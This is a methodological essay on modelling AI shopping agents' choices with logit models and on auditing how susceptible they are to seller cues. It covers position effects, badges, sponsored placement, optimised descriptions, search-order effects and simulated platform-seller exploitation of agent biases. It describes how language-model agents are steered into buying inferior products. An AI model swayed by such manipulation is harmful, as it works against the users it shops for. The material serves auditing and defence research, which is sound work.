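Interactions can also be hard to predict from theory. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium products. A cue in the prompt described the purchase either as a treat or as something practical, such as a routine replacement. On average, the models chose the premium product more than twice as often when the purchase was described as a treat. A theory of human choice predicts that thinking of a purchase as a treat makes people less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. In the ten models where the team could measure this, only 26% of model-cue combinations showed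 both changes. Qwen 3 32B became more sensitive to both price and quality under one cue and less sensitive to both under another, which could be a change in scale. These cues describe the user's purpose, so an agent may be right to respond to them.

Ten features have 45 possible pairwise interactions. In a balanced experiment, estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes about four times as many trials. An analyst should therefore choose a few interactions in advance, starting with the one between the cue and price.

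### Rules that no weighted sum describes

In a logit, a low enough price can always make up for a bad rating. Some decision rules do not allow this. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes two from psychology. Under "take the best", the chooser looks at the most important attribute on which the options differ and ignores everything else. Under "tallying", the chooser counts the attributes on which each option is better, but not how much better it is.

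Suppose an agent buys the higher-rated of two lamps 95% of the time, regardless of their prices or how far apart their ratings are. If half the pairs in an experiment differ by 0.1 stars and half by 0.5, a logit will estimate a weight of about 10 per star. It then predicts that the agent chooses the higher-rated lamp 73% of the time at the small gap and 99% at the large one. A plot of choices against the rating gap would reveal the error, because the share of choices going to the higher-rated lamp jumps to 95% as soon as the ratings differ and stays there. Raising the price of the higher-rated lamp would also test for this rule, since an agent that follows it would keep buying that lamp just as often.

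A logit with enough weight on ratings can reproduce the choices made by a strict version of this rule on any finite set of pages. But the estimated weight then has no upper limit, as in the earlier cases of separation, and we can learn little from it about how much the agent values a star.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) provides some evidence that language models choose by weighted sums. Models from four families, including GPT-5-mini, chose between options with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. A logit fitted to 400 problems predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new ones. This doesn't rule out "take the best", because a rule that uses only one attribute might predict the choices about as well. Asking the agent for its rule is also unreliable, because only 61% of the time did the attribute a model named as most important match the one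 the logit identified.

In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a richer model called elimination by aspects. The chooser picks a desirable feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, then discards every option that lacks it and repeats until one option remains. The model handles the red and blue buses well because they share almost every feature, so they are usually kept or discarded together. To use it for lamps, an analyst has to turn prices and ratings into yes-or-no features, such as "under $40", and allow for every order in which the agent might apply them. The model also satisfies regularity, so it can't explain the attraction effect.

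A mixture of fixed rules is easier to interpret. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) uses eight rules for choosing between gambles, including one that always picks the option on the left and one that always picks the option on the right. An analyst could estimate how often an agent's choices follow each rule, but only from pages on which the rules disagree.

### Options the agent never considers

An agent can't respond to a price or a badge it hasn't seen. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which assistant agents search for businesses and contact them for a user. Most of the models tested contacted only a small fraction of the businesses available, however many the search returned. Longer lists also reduced consumer welfare. GPT-4o had the smallest decline, 4.3% when the search returned 100 results instead of three.

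A logit treats an unseen option as an unattractive one, which distorts the other weights. Suppose an agent opens a lamp's page in 20% of trials and buys the lamp in half of those, or 10% of all trials. Adding a badge with a weight of 1 to the page raises the purchase rate from 50% to 73% when the agent opens the page, and from 10% to 14.6% across all trials. A logit fitted to the overall purchase rates would estimate the badge's weight at 0.43. It would also predict that a strong enough badge could push the overall rate towards 100%, although the rate can't exceed 20% unless the agent opens the page more often.

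A consideration-set model averages over the sets of options that the agent might have looked at:

P(j) = Σ π(C)·P(j | C)

Here π(C) is the probability that the agent considers exactly the options in C. Eight listings have 255 possible sets, so the analyst usually has to assume that the agent considers each listing independently. The analyst often can't tell from purchases alone whether the agent dislikes a lamp or overlooks it. With a browsing agent, the best solution is to record which pages it opens and fit the logit only to those. Allouah and colleagues left out navigation to isolate the final choice, so their ACES weights don't measure how often agents overlook a product. When an agent reads the whole list in its prompt, there are no page visits to record, and the analyst has to look for listings whose sales barely respond to their price or rating.

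### Preferences that depend on the question

A different question about the same options can produce a different preference. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on LessWrong, describes an experiment with 28 pairs of gambles and four models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In each pair, one gamble offered a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large one. The models chose between the gambles and, in separate sessions, set a selling price for each.

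If a model chooses the safer gamble with probability p and prices it higher with probability q, the two answers disagree with probability

p·(1 − q) + (1 − p)·q

The average disagreement was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Some disagreement is inevitable if both answers are random, but the difference between p and q sets a minimum, which averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. In most of the conflicts, the model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, as people also do.

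Format also changes how much cues affect choices. When Buecheler and colleagues gave Jev the product information as structured data instead of text, the price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%. Rajput and colleagues found that asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label made its answers almost independent of the other labels, but choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points.

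An analyst can check whether an agent's weights change between formats by fitting a logit to choices in one format and using it to predict choices in another. If the weights differ only by a common factor, one extra scale parameter for each format is enough. Otherwise, each format needs its own weights, and the analyst has to test the format that the agent will use in practice.

### Checking a fitted model

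The analyst should first test the model on choices that weren't used to fit it. These should come from new choice sets, because the model could predict repeated trials of the same page by memorising it. New products are a harder test than new arrangements of old ones, and changing the number of listings also tests IIA. The analyst should compare the model's accuracy with the highest accuracy achievable. If an agent buys its favourite lamp on a page 70% of the time, no model can correctly predict more than 70% of its purchases there.

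The second is calibration. Among listings with a predicted chance of about 20%, the agent should buy roughly one in five, and this should hold separately for each position and for listings with and without the cue. A simple comparison of totals on the original data will always look good, because maximum likelihood makes the following two sums equal for every feature x in the model:

Σ x(bought) = Σ Σ P(k)·x(k)

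When a logit model is fitted by maximum likelihood, the total of each feature in the model over the products the agent bought equals the total the model predicts. A model with a badge term therefore predicts the correct number of badged purchases in the data used to fit it, even if the model is badly wrong. To test the model, the analyst should use new data or combinations of features that have no term of their own, such as badged lamps in first place that cost much more than their rivals.

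The third check uses simulated agents. The analyst writes a program that chooses by a logit with known weights, runs it on the same pages as the real agent, and fits the model to its choices. If the estimates don't match the known weights, the experiment has too few trials or its features vary together too closely. Simulating an agent that breaks the model's assumptions is just as useful, for instance one that looks only at ratings or only at the first three listings. If the first two checks don't flag that agent, they would probably miss the same behaviour in a real one. Buchanan and Foster ran this kind of test with a real language model when they recovered preset preferences from retrained copies of Llama 3.1 8B.

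### What a wrong logit is still good for

A logit that misdescribes an agent can still summarise average effects within the tested range. Cherep and colleagues obtained similar average effects from a logit and a linear model, although neither can describe 17 different agents exactly. The equality of sums also guarantees that a logit with a badge term reproduces the number of badge purchases in the experiment.

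But an experimenter could have counted those purchases without a model. Researchers estimate weights to predict choices when the products, prices or rivals change, and a misspecified logit is least reliable for those predictions. For example, the ACES weights greatly understated how often Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the one discounted listing among eight otherwise identical ones.

The estimated weights also depend on which pages the experimenter used. If two laboratories tested the same agent, which buys the higher-rated lamp 95% of the time regardless of the gap, they could get very different results. A laboratory whose lamps always differ by 0.1 stars would estimate a rating weight of 29 per star, while one whose lamps always differ by 0.5 would estimate 6. Each logit would fit its own data perfectly, but someone comparing the weights would wrongly conclude that the first laboratory's agent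 cares five times as much about ratings as the second's.

The defence is more convincing when comparing several cues on the same agent, with the same products and page layout. It also works for a price-equivalent if the experiment included prices on both sides of the point where the agent is equally likely to choose either option, because the estimate then depends mainly on observed choices near that point. A published weight should come with the range of prices, ratings and list lengths used to estimate it, so that readers can tell whether they are interpolating or extrapolating.

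## From an average weight to an agent's exposure in use

A published weight describes an agent's average response to the cues an experimenter tested, but a seller will look for the cue that sells most. An agent's exposure therefore depends on its strongest responses as well as its typical ones, and on how closely the experiment resembles the shops where the agent buys.

### The average cue and the best one

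Let s(c) be the agent's susceptibility to cue c, which is the weight it gives the cue minus the weight that the user's interests would justify. Let q(c) be the share of listings with a cue that use cue c, and let C be the set of cues a seller could use. Then

average susceptibility = Σ q(c)·s(c)

worst-case susceptibility = the largest s(c) for any c in C

In an invented example, two agents would each buy a certain lamp 10% of the time if shown none of a set of ten uninformative sentences.

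| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.5 on all ten sentences | 0.2 on nine, 3.2 on one |
| Average weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Buys the lamp, sentence picked at random | 15.5% | 18.1% |
| Buys the lamp, best sentence | 15.5% | 73.2% |

The two agents have the same average susceptibility, but a seller who finds the right sentence can sell to agent F almost three times out of four. An auditor who tests only five of the ten sentences has a 50% chance of missing that sentence, and if they miss it, they would conclude that F is the safer agent. The average can also rise while the agent stays the same, because q changes as sellers copy the sentences that work.

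Real cues differ in a similar way, but by less. In the nine-cue test by Buecheler and colleagues, the average price-equivalent for GPT-4o was 9.0%, and the cues chosen as best averaged 22.2%. A seller can also increase the effect by choosing the wording. Twelve truthful rewrites of one product description, with the same facts and cues, had price-equivalents from 2.3% to 8.0%.

The worst case also depends on the listing's position. For Jev, the claim of 100,000 customers had a price-equivalent of 15.4% averaged over both positions, but it was over 26% when the product with the claim came first and 4.2% when it came second. A seller who can also buy the first position therefore gains more from the claim than the 15.4% average.

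### What a choice model can add

A choice model can rank the tested cues on one scale, but it tends to overestimate the weights of those at the top. Suppose nine cues all have a true weight of 0.5 and the experiment measures each with a standard error of 0.3. The highest of the nine estimates will average about 0.95, purely by chance. Buecheler and colleagues avoided this error, known as the winner's curse, by testing the chosen cues again.

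A model can also predict the effects of combinations that nobody has tested. Ten cues can be combined in 1,023 ways, but if their effects add together, ten weights are enough to predict them all. Buecheler and colleagues detected no interaction among three cues, but other influences do overlap. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces where agents search, open pages and place orders. Each request has one best product, and the team can switch on eight kinds of steering, such as sponsored placement and low-stock notices, without falsifying any facts.

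With no steering, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort bought the best product in all 60 episodes. With one kind of steering at a time, it did so in 63.3% to 98.3% of episodes, depending on the kind. With all eight kinds at once, it bought the best product in 51.7% of episodes, compared with the roughly 30% expected if the kinds acted independently. Several kinds probably mislead the agent in the same episodes, so combining their separately measured effects would overstate the total.

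The strongest tested cue gives only a lower bound on the worst case. If the tested cues are sentences sampled at random from a larger population, the analyst can also put an upper limit on the share of that population whose weight exceeds a given threshold. When none of ten sampled sentences exceeds it, the limit is 26%, at 95% confidence. When none of 300 does, the limit falls to 1%. But if 1% of sentences exceed the threshold, a seller who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

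Extreme value theory uses the shape of a sample's upper tail to forecast the largest value in a bigger sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to harmful requests. The study used risk estimates for 30% of 7,725 queries to forecast, fairly reliably, how likely the worst of the remaining queries was to exceed various thresholds. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. Its Gumbel-based method had a mean error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, which was lower than a log-normal method's 2.37 but still large.

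An auditor could forecast the strongest sales sentence in the same way, as long as sellers draw their sentences from the population the auditor sampled. But a seller who optimises a listing against the agent, as researchers have done with photographs, may find a cue that no random sample would contain.

### From one page to a search

In a one-page forced choice, the agent sees every option and has to pick one. An agent that searches also decides what to look at and when to stop. If the user just asks what to buy, there may be no fixed list of options. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out that the language model then produces its own set of brands, which can change from one request to the next.

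Part of the position effect measured in a forced choice probably carries over to use. Li and colleagues moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the search results. The agent then opened the product's page in all 60 episodes, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from 0. The 15 extra visits can account for at most 15 of those purchases. In the rest, the slot changed how the agent judged a product it would have looked at anyway, which is the kind of effect a forced choice measures.

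Other failures can occur only when a task spans several pages. In a catalogue with 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of episodes without steering and in none of the 50 episodes with steering, where it always stopped on the first page. In another test, the search results showed only a product's base price, and the price of the version the user needed appeared on the product's own page. GPT-5.6 Terra bought that product, which was never the best choice, in 35 of 60 episodes.

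The ranking of influences can change too. "Overall Pick" badges had large weights in ACES, but in CAVEAT, sponsored placement reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of best purchases by 36.7 percentage points, while badges and prominent ratings together reduced it by only 3.3. The two results don't conflict, because CAVEAT used a newer model and much more precise requests, but one couldn't have been predicted from the other.

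Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, compared an agent searching for evidence with one given all the evidence at once. They asked factual questions about invented events, such as who directed a symposium in 2003. The first page of search results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one irrelevant document. Only the order of the first two changed. The agent saw short excerpts and could search or open a document up to three times in total. In the comparison condition, it received five relevant documents in full and had no search tool.

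The table shows how many percentage points more often each model gave the wrong answer when the document supporting that answer came first. The last column is the share of search trials in which the model declined to choose an answer.

| Model | Active search | All evidence supplied | Declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
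| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |

The effect during search was statistically clear for every model except Fable 5, which returned too many empty responses. When all the evidence was supplied at once, the effect was clear only for Qwen3-Next. An audit that supplies everything at once could therefore miss most of an agent's sensitivity to order. But the conditions also differed in the amount of text shown and the cost of reading it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

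The same order effect can arise when an agent chooses which documents to open or when it chooses an answer. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right answer in 58 of 200 trials, and it gave the wrong answer in none of those 58. MiniMax M2.5 opened a supporting document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. Opus 5's main problem is that it reads too little before answering, but reading more would not be enough to fix MiniMax M2.5's errors. An analyst would model Opus 5's problem as a limited consideration set and MiniMax M2.5's as a weight on position.

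GLM-5 has the smallest effect in the table, mainly because it seldom answered. When it did, whether it was right depended almost entirely on which document came first. With the wrong document first, it answered in 17 of 198 trials and was wrong in at least 15. With the right document first, it answered in 27 trials and was wrong in at most two.

### Buying nothing

Economists call the possibility of choosing none of the listed items the outside option. It enters the logit as one more option, with utility V(0):

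P(j) = exp(V(j)) / [exp(V(0)) + Σ exp(V(k))]

Analysts usually set V(0) to zero and measure every product against it. Adding a constant to the utility of every product then changes the probabilities, because it makes buying something more or less attractive relative to buying nothing. The model can therefore represent a general price rise, or an instruction in the agent's prompt to be thrifty.

Suppose an agent buys nothing half the time and otherwise chooses evenly between two identical lamps. Adding a badge with a weight of 1.06 to one lamp raises that lamp's share from 25% to 49%. The other lamp's share falls from 25% to 17%, and the share of buying nothing falls from 50% to 34%. Two thirds of the badged lamp's extra sales are purchases the agent would not otherwise have made, a harm that a test cannot detect if it forces the agent to choose one of the lamps.

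The two-thirds figure comes from IIA, under which the badge draws choices from the other options in proportion to their shares. If the agent first decides whether to buy and only then which lamp, a nested logit with both lamps in one nest would fit better, and more of the badge's added sales would come from the other lamp. Telling these cases apart requires trials in which the agent can actually decline to buy.

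How often an agent declines every option depends partly on its instructions. *RewardRank* (2025) instructs a simulated shopper to be frugal and to buy only if every criterion is met. The web agents in *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) can reject every result on a page or go back and search again. An analyst should code these two actions as separate options, because the value of another search depends on what the agent expects to find.

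Refusals can also occur when the experiment doesn't allow them. Buecheler and colleagues asked for one of two labels, but 21% of Amazon Nova Pro's replies contained neither, so the researchers excluded the model. If they had dropped only the unusable replies, the estimated weights would have applied only to cases where the model makes a choice, and wouldn't have indicated which cases those are.

### When platforms and sellers both learn

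In the study of vertical tacit collusion, Affonso asks what happens when a platform and its sellers each learn to exploit an agent's biases without coordinating. The platform decides how far its ranking follows quality or sellers' bids, which product gets a badge, and whether to add a decoy. Six sellers decide how much to bid and how aggressively to optimise their descriptions. All of them learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. The buyer is a logit equation standing in for a language model, with these weights:

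| Influence | Weight | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| One of the top three places | 0.90 | ACES |
| First place, in addition | 0.40 | Language models finding facts in long texts |
| Last place | 0.15 | Language models finding facts in long texts |
| Platform badge | 1.20 | Studies of human customers |
| "Sponsored" label | −0.35 | Studies of people |
| Optimised description, per level (up to three) | 0.50 | Tests of cognitive biases in language models |
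| Decoy | 0.40 | Tests of language models, studies of people |

The outcome is consumer surplus, the quality of the purchased product minus its price. It averages 0.303 when the platform ranks by quality and nobody manipulates. From that baseline, it falls by 27.0% when only the platform learns, rises by 9.6% when only the sellers learn, and falls by 37.1% when both do. The separate effects add up to a fall of 17.4%, so the fall when both learn is 19.7 percentage points larger than their sum. Affonso attributes this to the platform's control over which products get the prominent places, where sellers' descriptions work best.

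These numbers rely on the assumption that quality and price hardly affect the agent's choices. Quality has a weight of 0.15 and price a weight of −0.30, so the utilities of the best and worst products differ by only 0.054, compared with a bonus of 1.3 for first place. Affonso justifies this imbalance with the finding from ACES that Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top row 77% of the time, but that figure measures only the effect of position. Allouah and colleagues estimated how much quality and price affect the agent's choices. With their weight on log price for Claude Sonnet 4, the price gap between the best and worst products would be worth 0.69 in utility, about 14 times what the simulation assumes.

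With such weak responses to quality and price, an agent without biases would choose almost at random. By the model's equation, the user's surplus would be about 0.139, less than the 0.191 that remains when the platform and sellers both exploit the biased agent. The starting surplus of 0.303 is high because the biased agent follows a platform that promotes the best products. In this simulation, the biases help the user until the platform stops ranking by quality.

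The extra harm also depends on the size of the biases. It is 16.0 points when all of them are half as large, but −5.6 points when they are 1.5 times as large. A change of interface can shift a weight by at least that much, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4's badge weight in ACES. To test a higher weight on quality, Affonso divides the biases by three and treats this as equivalent to tripling the quality weight. Both changes give the same ratios between weights, but dividing the biases gives a lower scale, so the agent still chooses almost at random between products of different quality.

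The importance of ranking is better supported. With position effects alone, surplus still falls by 29.4%. The sellers' learning raises surplus by 7–9% when the platform gives bids up to two thirds of the weight in its ranking, but cuts it by 69% when the platform ranks by bids alone. A more convincing simulation would take all its weights, including those on price and quality, from one agent tested in one interface.

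### Making two audits comparable

Two audits can produce different results because the agents differ or because the audits were run differently. To rule out the second explanation, auditors need to use the same test conditions and report them in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

The **model version** should be a dated snapshot, since an update can change a model's weights without changing its name. Li and colleagues list snapshot dates for most of their models. Buecheler and colleagues used the general names for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI can point to a new version at any time. They limited the risk by running all the GPT-4o cue conditions for each product category in one day, but ran the control without cues eight days later.

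Auditors should publish the full prompt, because even the order in which a user lists criteria can affect what an agent buys. Li and colleagues asked for products that were best on two criteria, without ranking the criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the inspected product that was best on the first-mentioned criterion in 45 of 50 episodes with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.

The description of the interface should cover the page format, the number of results, the limit on steps, and whether the agent can decline. Xiao and Yu ran three versions of their search test, with different rules for counting tool calls and building the first page. Across the three versions, the effect of the first result was 7.0, 36.0 and 26.0 points for Opus 5, and 28.0, 20.0 and 7.6 points for GLM-5. GLM-5 was therefore far more susceptible than Opus 5 in the first version, but less susceptible in the other two.

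A report needs to give the exact sentences used as cues, how the auditor found or wrote them, what the rival product had instead, and whether the auditor retested the strongest cue. It should also give the average, spread and maximum of the cues' effects.

The **rival options** matter as much as the cues. In the ABxLab experiments by Cherep and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product reached 93.2 points when ratings were equal, and price effects were somewhat weaker when ratings differed. A report should therefore include every product's price, rating and position, and the agent's choices without a cue.

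Uncertainty estimates should reflect the number of products as well as the number of trials. Suppose a badge's weight varies between lamps with a standard deviation of 0.5. With six lamps, the standard error of the average weight cannot fall below 0.20, however many trials the experiment runs. Reducing it to 0.10 takes at least 25 lamps. Buecheler and colleagues rightly calculated their intervals by resampling whole pairs of products, but they warn that with six pairs per category the intervals may still be too narrow. An auditor who wants to generalise to other cues should resample the sentences as well.
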